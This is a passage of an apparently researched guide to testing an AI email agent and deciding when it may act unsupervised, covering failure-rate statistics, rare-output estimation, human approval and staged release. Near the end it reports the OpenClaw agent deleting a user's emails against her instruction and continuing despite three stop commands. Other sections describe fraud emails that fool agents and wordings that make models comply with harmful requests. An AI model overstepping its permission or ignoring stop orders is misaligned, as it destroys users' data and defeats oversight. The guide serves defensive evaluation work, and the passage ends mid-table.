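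Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that these methods work for any model, but their proof assumes that future messages resemble the test messages. If the agent becomes confident about a new kind of question in March, a test run in February doesn't cover it.

### From one message to a year of mail

Even at a serious failure rate of 0.1% per message, the chance of at least one serious failure in 1,000 messages is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The wholesaler receives 1,000 order-status messages in less than three weeks.

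An agent with a failure rate just under the 0.5% limit would have about 100 serious failures a year on the wholesaler's 20,000 order-status messages. An agent that passes probably has a lower rate, but the test hasn't ruled this one out. Taneja and Weber therefore recommend basing the limit on the number of failures a business can accept in a given period. If the wholesaler can accept an average of one a year, the limit is 0.005%, and the agent would have to handle about 60,000 messages without a serious failure, which is three years of order-status mail. If it can accept 20 a year, the limit is 0.1%, and the test needs 2,995 messages. That is twice the wholesaler's current order-status test set, but well within its archive.

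The wholesaler can also limit its exposure by promoting the agent for a limited time. Over 20 working days, the agent would handle 1,600 order-status messages. If its serious failure rate is within the 0.5% limit, the wholesaler would expect no more than eight serious failures before the next review.

When a failure takes more than one mistake, the risk may not grow in proportion to the number of messages. Suppose a stranger can get a café's order history only if the agent first confirms the café's account number and then accepts it as proof of identity. Each mistake has a 0.1% chance, and the stranger sends 100 emails. Formulas from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues put the risk at about 0.01% if every failed attempt forces the stranger to start again, but at about 0.5% if the stranger can reuse the account number and keep trying the second step. Clean single-email tests of the two steps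 would look the same in both cases. The formulas assume that the chance of each mistake stays at 0.1% whatever the stranger has learned from earlier replies, which is doubtful for a determined attacker.

### Whether the bar should rise with autonomy

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) define four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards. They say each higher level should require more test scenarios and a higher pass rate. They call this a design requirement and not a theorem. Their pilot study compared ways of writing scenarios, so it provides no evidence that stricter requirements at higher levels prevent harm.

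In Kaur's analysis, the evidence required for promotion depends on how likely the agent is to be unsafe before the test, and on how much worse it is to promote an unsafe agent than to delay a safe one. Suppose the wholesaler thinks its agent is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.5% or 0.25%. After 598 clean messages, the lower rate is about 4.5 times as likely as the higher one. That justifies promotion if promoting an agent with the higher rate is less than 4.5 times as bad as holding back one with the lower rate. If it is ten times as bad, the wholesaler needs 918 clean messages, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 1,836.

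Giving an agent more autonomy over the same mail usually makes its mistakes more harmful, so the pass bar should usually rise with the autonomy level. But even an agent that only sorts mail can lose a legal notice, so it makes more sense to base the bar on the harm a failure would do and the number of messages than on the level alone.

A higher pass rate is also no use unless it is based on enough messages. Tuan and Sanyal's system approves an agent that passes 95% of its scenarios. An agent that passes 19 out of 20 meets that standard, but its true failure rate could still be 22%. Even a true failure rate of 5% would mean four failures a day in the wholesaler's order-status mail.

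Taneja and Weber's software never lets an agent earn the right to perform 13 of its 33 kinds of action unattended, however many clean messages it handles. These include deleting a repository and changing who has access to a system. Taneja and Weber argue that a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible.

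## Rare failures with high costs

A random sample of 3,000 messages has only a 26% chance of including any of the wholesaler's five yearly bank-details requests. If the wholesaler instead tests the agent on all five and it handles them correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 45% under the zero-failure formula. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% would require 299 cases without a failure, which would take 60 years to collect.

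Rare, costly failures barely change the average score. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 messages in a year and makes ordinary errors on 500 of them, each costing £20. Its score is 99% and its errors cost £10,000. If it also accepts one fake request to change a supplier's bank details, and the next £40,000 payment to that supplier goes to a fraudster, the total cost rises to £50,000 but the score falls by only 0.002 percentage points.

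For mail like this, the wholesaler needs to calculate expected loss, which is the chance of each failure multiplied by its cost, added up over the year. It can estimate the cost from its payment records. The chance is much harder to estimate, but the wholesaler has several ways to learn more about it than it can from five test cases.

### Searching for near misses

The wholesaler can have a language model read all 50,000 archived messages and flag anything that affects where money goes, then have staff read what it flags. As well as the five known requests, the search should look for near misses:

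- an invoice with a different account number from the one on file
- a supplier who wants to change the phone number on its record
- a demand for early payment because of an "audit"
- a request that a clerk found suspicious and refused

All of these test whether the agent accepts an email as proof of who sent it. Any failure is worth fixing, although the failure rate on near misses is not the failure rate on bank-details requests.

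The search will probably miss some messages. Suppose it flags 300, and staff then read a random 3,000 of the remaining 49,700 without finding anything dangerous. Up to 0.1% of the unflagged messages, or about 50, could still be dangerous, which is ten times the number of requests the wholesaler knows about.

### Oversampling and reweighting

To combine risky messages with ordinary mail in one estimate, the wholesaler weights each category by its share of the archive, as before. Statisticians call each category a stratum. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply the standard estimator to the testing of models:

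estimated average = (1/N) × Σ Nₕ × (average result in stratum h)

Here Nₕ is the number of messages in stratum h and N is the number in the whole archive. The result can be an error count or a loss in pounds. Leaving out the 1/N gives the total for the year. The table shows how this might look for the wholesaler.

| Stratum | Messages | Tested | Failures found | Estimated failures a year | Cost of each | Estimated loss |
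|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | 48,995 | 2,500 | 25 | 490 | £20 | £9,800 |
| Other risky mail | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 | £100 | £10,000 |
| Bank details | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | £40,000 | £0 |

The agent failed on 2.5% of the test messages, but its estimated failure rate on the whole archive is 590 in 50,000, or 1.2%. Oversampling makes the loss estimate more precise. The estimated total loss is £19,800, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about £2,100. A uniform sample of the same size would have a standard error of about £4,300, because it would contain only about 60 of the other risky messages.

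The most precise split, known as Neyman allocation, allocates tests to each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its results. For the wholesaler, that means about 2,300 ordinary messages and 700 risky ones. The spread has to be estimated from a pilot test, and the estimate can be misleading. If the first 20 messages in a stratum produce no failures, the estimated spread is zero, and a simple rule would allocate no more tests to that stratum. Morikawa and colleagues found that such rules could increase the error more than tenfold when the pilot was small. Their method accounts for uncertainty in the spread and continues to test strata with little data. On a set of real online comments, its error stayed within about 8% of the ideal split's.

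The estimator also gives the bank-details row a standard error of zero, because the wholesaler tested every such message in the archive. That is correct for last year's five requests but doesn't measure the uncertainty about next year's. If one request a year is fake and the agent's failure rate is somewhere between 0% and 45%, the expected loss is between £0 and £18,000. The upper figure is nearly as large as the rest of the table combined, and the archive has no more requests to sample to narrow the range.

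### Why 299 variants are not 299 cases

Staff can write more test requests by varying the supplier, the amount, the wording or the request's place in the thread. If they write about 60 variants of each real request and the agent handles all 299 requests correctly, the formula for independent messages gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

But an agent tends to get variants of one message all right or all wrong. If it catches a fake because one letter of the sender's domain is wrong, it will probably catch 60 rewrites with the same wrong letter. The wholesaler still won't know whether the agent would catch a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. Miller points out that a group of test questions whose results always agree counts as a single observation. If the results agree within each group of variants, the 299 variants count as only five cases, and the upper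 bound is 45% again.

Between these extremes, the bound depends on how strongly the results within each group are correlated. A beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of about 7% with a correlation of 0.3 and about 16% with a correlation of 0.6. Testing a new kind of fraud provides much more information than testing more variants of the same five messages, which add little. The wholesaler could get examples of new kinds from its bank, its suppliers or published fraud cases.

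Even these bounds apply only to requests like the ones staff wrote. Kaur shows that a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the test messages to real ones. An agent could correctly handle every request the staff think of and still fail on most of the requests fraudsters send.

Kaur suggests checking a test against a model known to be unsafe. The wholesaler could remove the rule about phoning suppliers from a copy of the agent's instructions and run the same variants on it. If the weakened copy also passes, the variants are too easy.

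The same reasoning applies when a tester attacks the agent and revises each email after seeing the response. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many emails it contains. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the agent is safe increase ninefold. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe agents, and still 90% of unsafe ones, a failed campaign would increase those odds only 1.5-fold.

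A template makes it easier to find which details cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned school maths problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were rare but concentrated, and in one template, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method identifies which values go with failures, tests those more often, and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate, though most savings were far smaller.

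The wholesaler could write a template for test emails, with slots for the sender's domain, the reason for the change, the amount due and the urgency. It might find that the agent fails mainly when a request arrives in the middle of a thread about a real invoice. The overall failure rate on emails made from the template would still not be an estimate of the failure rate on next year's mail.

### Rare outputs on a known message

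A model's output varies between runs, so an agent that receives a request to change bank details might ask for a phone check in 999 runs and accept the new details in the thousandth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

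Ten thousand tries per message takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations towards those it shows on unsafe examples, which makes it produce harmful outputs more often. They then weight each harmful output by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. For example, if the altered model produces 100 harmful outputs in 500 tries, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated rate is (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

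Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most extreme of 25 rewordings raised a model's estimated chance of complying from about one in a million to 19%. These requests were for harmful content, so the size of the effect may not carry over to supplier emails, but the finding is another reason to test each request in several wordings.

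Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the related problem that a model in use receives far more messages than any test contains. They estimate the chance of a bad output for each test message and extrapolate from the ten highest. If p is the highest chance among n messages, they find that −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n.

Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a bad output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter again, to 2.25, the riskiest message in 10,000 has about a 0.6% chance.

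When Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a growing risk but too rough to decide whether an agent passes, because if the forecast is 0.6%, the actual value could be 0.06% or 6%.

This method suits the wholesaler's order-status mail better than its bank-details requests, because Jones and colleagues assume that future messages resemble the tested ones. That is reasonable for cafés' questions about milk but not for messages from fraudsters. The wholesaler could run the agent 100 times on each of its 1,500 test messages and forecast the worst case among a year's 20,000 messages. That would take 150,000 runs, but Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on messages unlikely to be among the ten worst.

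Other methods can measure even rarer outputs, but researchers have tested them mostly on small models and simple tasks:

- Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training, then push it back past its original state until failures are common enough to count. From there they extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. The tests used one small model and short pieces of code.
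- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare output, then reweight the results. They estimated chances as low as one in a billion. Most of their test events were the appearance of particular words in short texts.
- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly rewrite part of a text and tend to keep changes that make it more unusual. They measured how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

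Importance sampling can give far too low an estimate if the altered model rarely produces the kind of failure that the real one does. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, importance sampling gave about a hundredth of the true rate, while their extrapolation was off by less than a third.

These methods also need the model's weights or detailed output probabilities. A business that uses a model through a vendor's service usually has neither, so it can only run the agent on each message many times. A thousand runs on one message without a failure would show that the agent fails on that message less than 0.3% of the time.

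These tests can reveal rare outputs only on messages the tester already has. If a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox and continues a real conversation about a real invoice, the agent might accept the new payment details every time, and rerunning last year's five requests would never reveal that. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testers can't list every way an agent may fail, so costly or irreversible actions need supervision while the agent is running.

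### Limits that work without an estimate

The wholesaler can reduce the damage from a failure without knowing how likely it is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending others, including irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar ones, to a person. The software around the agent has to enforce this division, because an email that misleads the agent may also cause it to ignore its instructions.

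**Actions that always need approval.** The agent can propose a change to bank details but never make one, whatever its test scores. The software should block every change the agent tries to make to the bank-details field, because a rule that relies on recognising bank-details requests may miss a disguised one. Changes to a supplier's phone number or email address need the same protection, or a fraudster could get the phone number changed and later use the new number to "confirm" new bank details.

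**Payment and recipient limits.** If the refund system has a daily limit of £400 as well as a ceiling on each refund, an agent that approves every claim loses at most £400 before someone has to check the claims. When a supplier's bank account changes, the accounts software can cap the first payment to the new account at £500 until the supplier confirms by phone that it has arrived. The mail software can allow replies only to addresses already on the customer's record, and attachments only from that customer's own documents.

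Recipient limits should cover colleagues too. An agent with no access to bank details could still tell the accounts department that a supplier has "confirmed" its new account. A busy clerk might trust the agent's message more than the original email.

Delaying a reply by ten minutes helps only if something checks it in that time. A longer delay suits changes to bank details. The wholesaler could immediately text the supplier's old phone number, then wait five working days before using the new account, so that the real supplier has time to object.

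An email agent can save a proposed change beside the old record so that a clerk can restore the original. This works well for a delivery address if someone notices the mistake before the van leaves. A bank transfer may be impossible to recover, so it has to be checked before the money is sent.

**Confirmation through a second channel.** Before approving new bank details, a clerk phones the supplier on a number from an old contract or invoice. Replying to the email isn't enough, because a fraudster who controls the mailbox will answer, and the fraudster can also change the phone number in the email's signature.

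The phone call works against kinds of fraud that nobody has tested, because it doesn't depend on spotting anything wrong with the email. It can still fail if the clerk skips it or the fraudster has an accomplice at the supplier.

### The cost of approval

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple rule for when a check is worth its cost. Suppose an output is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and the chance of an error after review is r. Accepting the output without review costs (1 − q) × L on average, while reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is therefore cheaper when:

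q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose 1% of the agent's order-status replies are wrong, each error costs £20, and a clerk paid £18 an hour takes a minute to check a reply. Sending a reply unchecked costs 20p on average, while checking it costs 30p even if the clerk catches every error. On these figures, the agent should send the replies itself.

More review can be justified when one error leads to others. A wrong address in a customer record, unlike a wrong date in a single reply to a café, affects every delivery until someone corrects it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through later actions. In its example, reviewing about a fifth of actions is worthwhile even when the harm from each is only a third of the cost of a review. When the harm is 80% of that cost, almost every action needs review.

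Suppose one of the five yearly requests about bank details is fake and a successful fraud costs £40,000. Reading a request and phoning the supplier takes half an hour and costs £9, so checking all five costs £45 a year. The table compares the expected yearly cost with and without approval, assuming the clerk misses either 10% or 50% of the fakes that fool the agent.

| Share of fakes that fool the agent | No approval | Approval, clerk misses 10% | Approval, clerk misses 50% |
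|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £40 | £49 | £65 |
| 1% | £400 | £85 | £245 |
| 10% | £4,000 | £445 | £2,045 |
| 45% | £18,000 | £1,845 | £9,045 |

If the clerk misses 10% of fakes, requiring approval is cheaper unless the agent falls for fewer than one fake in 800. To show that it does, the agent would have to be tested on about 2,400 independent fakes and fall for none of them. The wholesaler receives one fake a year, so keeping the approval is much easier than gathering enough evidence to drop it.

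The clerk's miss rate is also an assumption, and it can change the result a good deal. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, calculated how many cases need human review to reach a given level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of reviewers from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. For bank details, approval would still be cheaper in every row except the top one if the clerk missed 50% of errors, but a clerk who approves everything unread adds cost without adding protection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measuring the miss rate by slipping known errors and near misses into the approval queue.

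Approval by a clerk may not be enough if attackers adapt. The six successful frauds a year in the earlier example would cost £240,000 without approval. A clerk who missed 10% of them would let through an average of 0.6 a year, at a cost of £24,000. If first payments to new accounts were also capped at £500, and any larger payment required a phone call first, the expected loss would fall to about £300, provided the calls caught the frauds that the clerk missed.

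### Whether permanent approval defeats the purpose

The main objection to always requiring approval is that the business loses much of the benefit it wanted from the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too much oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating work. It can also make reviews worse, because people check less carefully when requests are frequent or urgent.

For the wholesaler, these checks take little time because few messages need them. Checking five bank-details requests takes two and a half hours a year. If clerks also spend three minutes on each of the 1,000 other risky messages, that adds 50 hours. Checking every message for one minute would take more than 800 hours. The agent can therefore handle up to 98% of the mail unsupervised, provided it passes the ordinary tests for those categories.

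The agent can also save time on messages that need approval. It can find the supplier's old contract, compare the sender's address with earlier ones and show the clerk the phone number on file. The clerk then only has to call the supplier and decide whether to approve the request.

The objection becomes stronger if the list of protected actions grows. A manager who adds a category after every mistake may end up requiring approval for all complaints, all refunds and all replies to large customers. If that covers 30% of the mail, clerks must review 60 emails a day, and a fake bank-details request is one of 15,000 they review in a year. The wholesaler should reserve permanent approval for actions where a single failure would be very expensive and hard to undo, and use tests, limits and sampling for the rest.

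## Shadow runs, approved drafts and staged release

For mail that doesn't need permanent approval, the wholesaler can follow a successful replay with three live stages.

| Stage | What it adds to a replay | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Current mail, live records, no later information to leak | How cafés respond to the agent |
| Approved drafts | What clerks change before sending | How often the agent would fail without a clerk |
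| Staged release | How cafés respond | Rare failures, new attacks, slow changes in behaviour |

### Running the agent beside the clerks

In a shadow run, the agent receives each message as it arrives and proposes an action, while a clerk handles the message as usual. The software stores the proposal and sends nothing. The agent reads live records, so the wholesaler no longer has to rebuild the customer record as it stood on 3 March. Order lookups go to the real system, so they time out as often as they would after promotion.

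Two mistakes can spoil the comparison. If the agent works through the day's mail overnight, it can read the clerks' replies, which brings back hindsight leakage. If clerks can see the agent's proposals, their replies are no longer independent, because people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists this bias among the obstacles to good oversight.

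Hospitals have tried this with messages from patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including one by Small and colleagues that used drafts from a "silent validation", in which GPT-4 wrote replies that were not shown to staff. Sixteen doctors then graded 126 of these drafts alongside 117 replies from healthcare staff. The drafts matched the staff's replies on information quality and on the share good enough to use, and did better on style. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the wholesaler could copy the study's design.

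A shadow run can't show what happens after the agent's first reply, because the café's next email responds to the clerk's reply rather than the agent's. Tools that change records are still stubs in a shadow run. A run of 20 working days covers about 4,000 messages and will probably include no bank-details request. Each candidate also takes a month to test this way.

### What clerks do with drafts

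At level 1, the clerk sends, edits or discards the agent's draft. An edit is more informative than a grade because it shows which words the clerk objected to.

The share of drafts that users send unedited is not a reliable score for an email agent, because it doesn't show how many of those emails contained a mistake. Vohra reports in *Introducing: Auto Drafts 2.0* that users of the email program Superhuman send 40% of its automatic drafts within a day, and that "60% are sent unedited". If the 60% refers to the drafts sent within a day, users sent 24% of all drafts unedited in that time. If it refers to all drafts, users sent at least a third of the unedited ones after the first day.

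An edit doesn't always mean the draft was wrong. According to Superhuman's help page, the program leaves a placeholder when it can't infer a detail such as a date or name. A user who fills in the placeholder has edited the draft, even though leaving the gap was better than guessing.

The figures also depend on which messages get drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. If the 19.4% is a share of all drafts, staff used one for nearly every message they answered. They used only about 4% of all drafts if it is a share of the drafts for answered messages.

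Approval rates can change for reasons unrelated to quality. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Afshar and colleagues in which doctors used 17.5% of GPT-4's drafts. The figure rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up, but the follow-up had added 17 nurses to the 27 doctors. When the team rewrote the model's instructions, staff gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but didn't use more of them. Only 2.6% of drafts went out with few or no edits.

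Drafts don't always save time. Tai-Seale and colleagues, also in the review, found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply as before and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in newer drafts can leave doctors with more editing to do.

The wholesaler can learn more from its edits if clerks mark each one as style, missing information, wrong fact or wrong decision. It can then count wrong facts and wrong decisions as errors on the severity scale it used for the replay.

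### Why a clean record can mislead

Suppose clerks correct errors in 16 of 1,600 order-status drafts, or 1%. Three very different agents could produce that record:

| Errors in the drafts | Share clerks catch | Corrections | Errors cafés receive now | Errors cafés would receive after promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 32 | 50% | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 160 | 10% | 16 | 144 | 160 |

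The correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that clerks catch. A draft may go out unedited because it was good or because the clerk didn't read it, so a low correction rate alone doesn't show that the agent can work without review. Even if clerks catch every error, a month in which no café received a wrong date is weak evidence about the next month if the agent starts sending its own replies, because clerks may have corrected wrong dates in its drafts.

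A catch rate of 10% is plausible. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If clerks tired in the same way, the correction rate would fall by more than two thirds even if the agent didn't improve.

Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

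Reading a mammogram is harder than checking a delivery date, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of the ten correct suggestions. But a clerk reviewing a good email agent's drafts also starts with a long run of correct ones and then has to notice the first bad one.

Clerks who say they are checking carefully may still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. People who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks or misread the evidence. A better interface may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

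Clerks may also get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and keeping their skills in use. For one order-status message in ten, the wholesaler could hide the agent's draft until the clerk has written and sent a reply. This would keep clerks in practice and provide independent replies to compare with the agent's drafts.

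### Planting errors in the drafts

The wholesaler can measure how often the clerk catches errors by planting some in the drafts. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), which proposes that agents earn autonomy one skill at a time, recommends periodic checks of this kind. The software might alter two drafts a day, changing a delivery date in one and attaching another café's invoice to the other. If the clerk approves an altered draft, the software withholds it and shows the clerk the original.

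Over 20 working days, that makes 40 planted errors. Suppose clerks catch 30 of them, or 75%, and correct 24 real errors among 1,600 drafts. The estimated number of real errors is then 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32, or 2% of drafts. With 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 59% to 87%, which puts the number of real errors between about 27 and 41. This range doesn't allow for chance variation in the 24 corrected errors.

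A clean record has to be discounted for missed errors, just as it would be with an imperfect judge. If review catches 75% of errors, 1,600 drafts with no errors found are about as strong evidence as 1,200 drafts checked perfectly.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate probably makes the agent look slightly better than it is. Planting too many could also make clerks more alert than usual. They should know that the checks exist, and the wholesaler shouldn't use the results to discipline them, or they may focus on finding planted errors instead of reading the drafts.

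### Letting some cafés hear from the agent

A staged release is the first test in which cafés reply to the agent's own messages. The wholesaler might start with 10% of order-status messages, then move to 25%, 50% and all of them. It should randomly assign whole cafés to the agent or to clerks, because if a café hears from both, its responses can't be attributed to either one. Random assignment also avoids a bias in past mail, where clerks' reasons for choosing a reply may also have affected the outcome.

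The useful measures are those the archive couldn't provide, such as how many cafés write again within two days, phone instead, or complain after a delivery. At a 25% share, the agent handles about 400 order-status messages in 20 working days and clerks handle 1,200. If 15% of the clerks' replies lead to a second email, the comparison would probably detect a rate of 21% for the agent but usually miss a rate of 17%. Messages from the same café tend to have similar results, so the comparison is somewhat less sensitive than this.

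Some effects take more than a month to appear, or appear only when the agent handles a larger share of the mail. For example, cafés may learn which claims go through without a photo, or the agent may promise the same ten crates twice. Fraudsters also have little reason to study an agent that rarely answers them.

Intercom already sells software for this kind of release. Its *Announcing Evals and Releases* (August 2026) describes two additions to its Fin agent that go well beyond Batch test's single questions. An Eval is a group of simulated conversations on one theme, such as refunds, which staff can generate from real ones. Rules and a model judge mark each conversation pass or fail, and a conversation must meet every criterion to pass. A Release is a separate copy of Fin's content, instructions and procedures that staff can edit and test without affecting customers. They can then publish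 it to everyone, increase its traffic gradually or run an A/B test against the current version.

If something goes wrong, staff can pause the rollout or reverse it in one step. A third tool checks live conversations, and staff can turn the ones it flags into new tests. The sequence is sensible, but the source is Intercom's account of its own product. It includes praise from customers but no figures on how well Evals predict live results. The measures Intercom names for A/B tests (resolution, escalation and satisfaction) don't reliably catch a friendly reply with the wrong delivery date.

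### The inbox that was too big

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. Yue had told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same workflow had worked on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent program shortens a long session to make room for more. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

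Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails and quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake". She said weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. She had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but thought she might have missed something, so the lost instruction, which is her own diagnosis, may not be the full explanation.

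The toy inbox never filled the agent's memory, so more weeks of testing on it wouldn't have helped. The replay in the earlier sections could also have missed the problem, because it starts the agent afresh on each message and no session gets long enough for compaction. A full-length session on a copy of the real inbox, with a stubbed delete tool, would probably have caught it, as would a shadow run on the real inbox. In either case, the log would have shown repeated deletion requests that nobody had approved.

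Approval would also have worked if the software had enforced it. Yue's rule existed only as text in the agent's session, where compaction could remove it. OpenClaw later reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval first, but that is also just text. A tool that can't delete anything without a click from the user doesn't depend on the agent's memory, and neither does a limit of, say, 20 deletions an hour.

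The wholesaler should also rehearse stopping the agent while it is in the middle of a task. A manager who is away from the office should be able to cut off its access to the mailbox from a phone.

### Two proposals for promotion and demotion

People tend to give agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy. With a written rule, the business at least has to state its basis for giving an agent more freedom.

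Weber and Taneja, who also wrote the proposal on clean approvals discussed earlier, divide an agent's outputs for each skill into windows of equal size. The correction rate is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a tier if it meets these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
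3. If the business has a validated quality scorer, enough of the outputs reach the required score.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system needs no authorisation to lower the agent's tier when the correction rate passes a second limit, or when requests look too different from those the agent has handled before. To move up again, the agent has to meet all the conditions again.

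Suppose the wholesaler uses windows of 100 drafts and a limit of 2%. An agent with 6, 4, 3 and then 2 corrections qualifies, but 2 corrections in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6%. The first condition also excludes an agent that never needs correcting, because it can't improve on zero. Yet an agent with a constant rate of 2% meets that condition by chance about 40% of the time. It would be better to drop the condition and apply the limit to the upper bound on the error rate, after adjusting for missed errors.

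The rule also counts a changed greeting and a disclosed invoice as one correction each. Once the agent works without approval, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate falls even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. The wholesaler would have to keep reviewing a random sample of sent mail for the demotion rule to work.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge the danger of complacency, but they haven't tested the rule, since no agent in their pilot earned or lost a promotion. The pilot compared ways of producing answers, using 40 to 60 prompts per arm and a model to score the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system used material from structured onboarding with an expert. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different method brought it back to 0.957.

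Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts from the evidence rather than the correction rate. A test result supports an agent's authority only if it is valid and still applies to current conditions. A careful replay from March remains valid in June, but it may no longer apply if the wholesaler has changed carriers since. The agent can then lose authority even though it is unchanged and has made no mistakes.

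| | Weber and Taneja | Shajari |
|---|---|---|
| What raises autonomy | Few corrections, and fewer than before | Evidence that is valid and applies now |
| The person's role | Authorises each promotion | Sets a ceiling that the agent can't exceed |
| What lowers autonomy | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar requests | Evidence that no longer applies, or a change of policy |
| What the authors tested | Ways of producing answers, not the promotion rule | Scripted scenarios with a simulated stockbroker |

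Shajari's tests show that the software follows its rules in one invented trading setting, and Shajari claims nothing more. Neither proposal includes evidence that it prevents harm.

The two approaches work fairly well together. Promotions are rare, so having a manager sign each one adds almost no work. Shajari's approach is better for temporary problems. If the order system goes down, the agent can go back to drafting and resume sending when the system recovers, without a new signature.

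Shajari also deals with actions that are already waiting when an agent loses authority. Suppose a reply enters the ten-minute delay at 10:00 and the wholesaler demotes the agent at 10:05. The software has to check the agent's level again at 10:10, or the reply will go out even though the agent no longer has permission to send it.

### A promotion record for the wholesaler

The wholesaler first caps the agent at level 3, because letting it run the whole mailbox would conflict with the approvals the wholesaler has made permanent. The wholesaler then writes down what each promotion requires. It chose the numbers below to suit its volume of mail and the error limits it set earlier.

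| Promotion | Evidence required | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|
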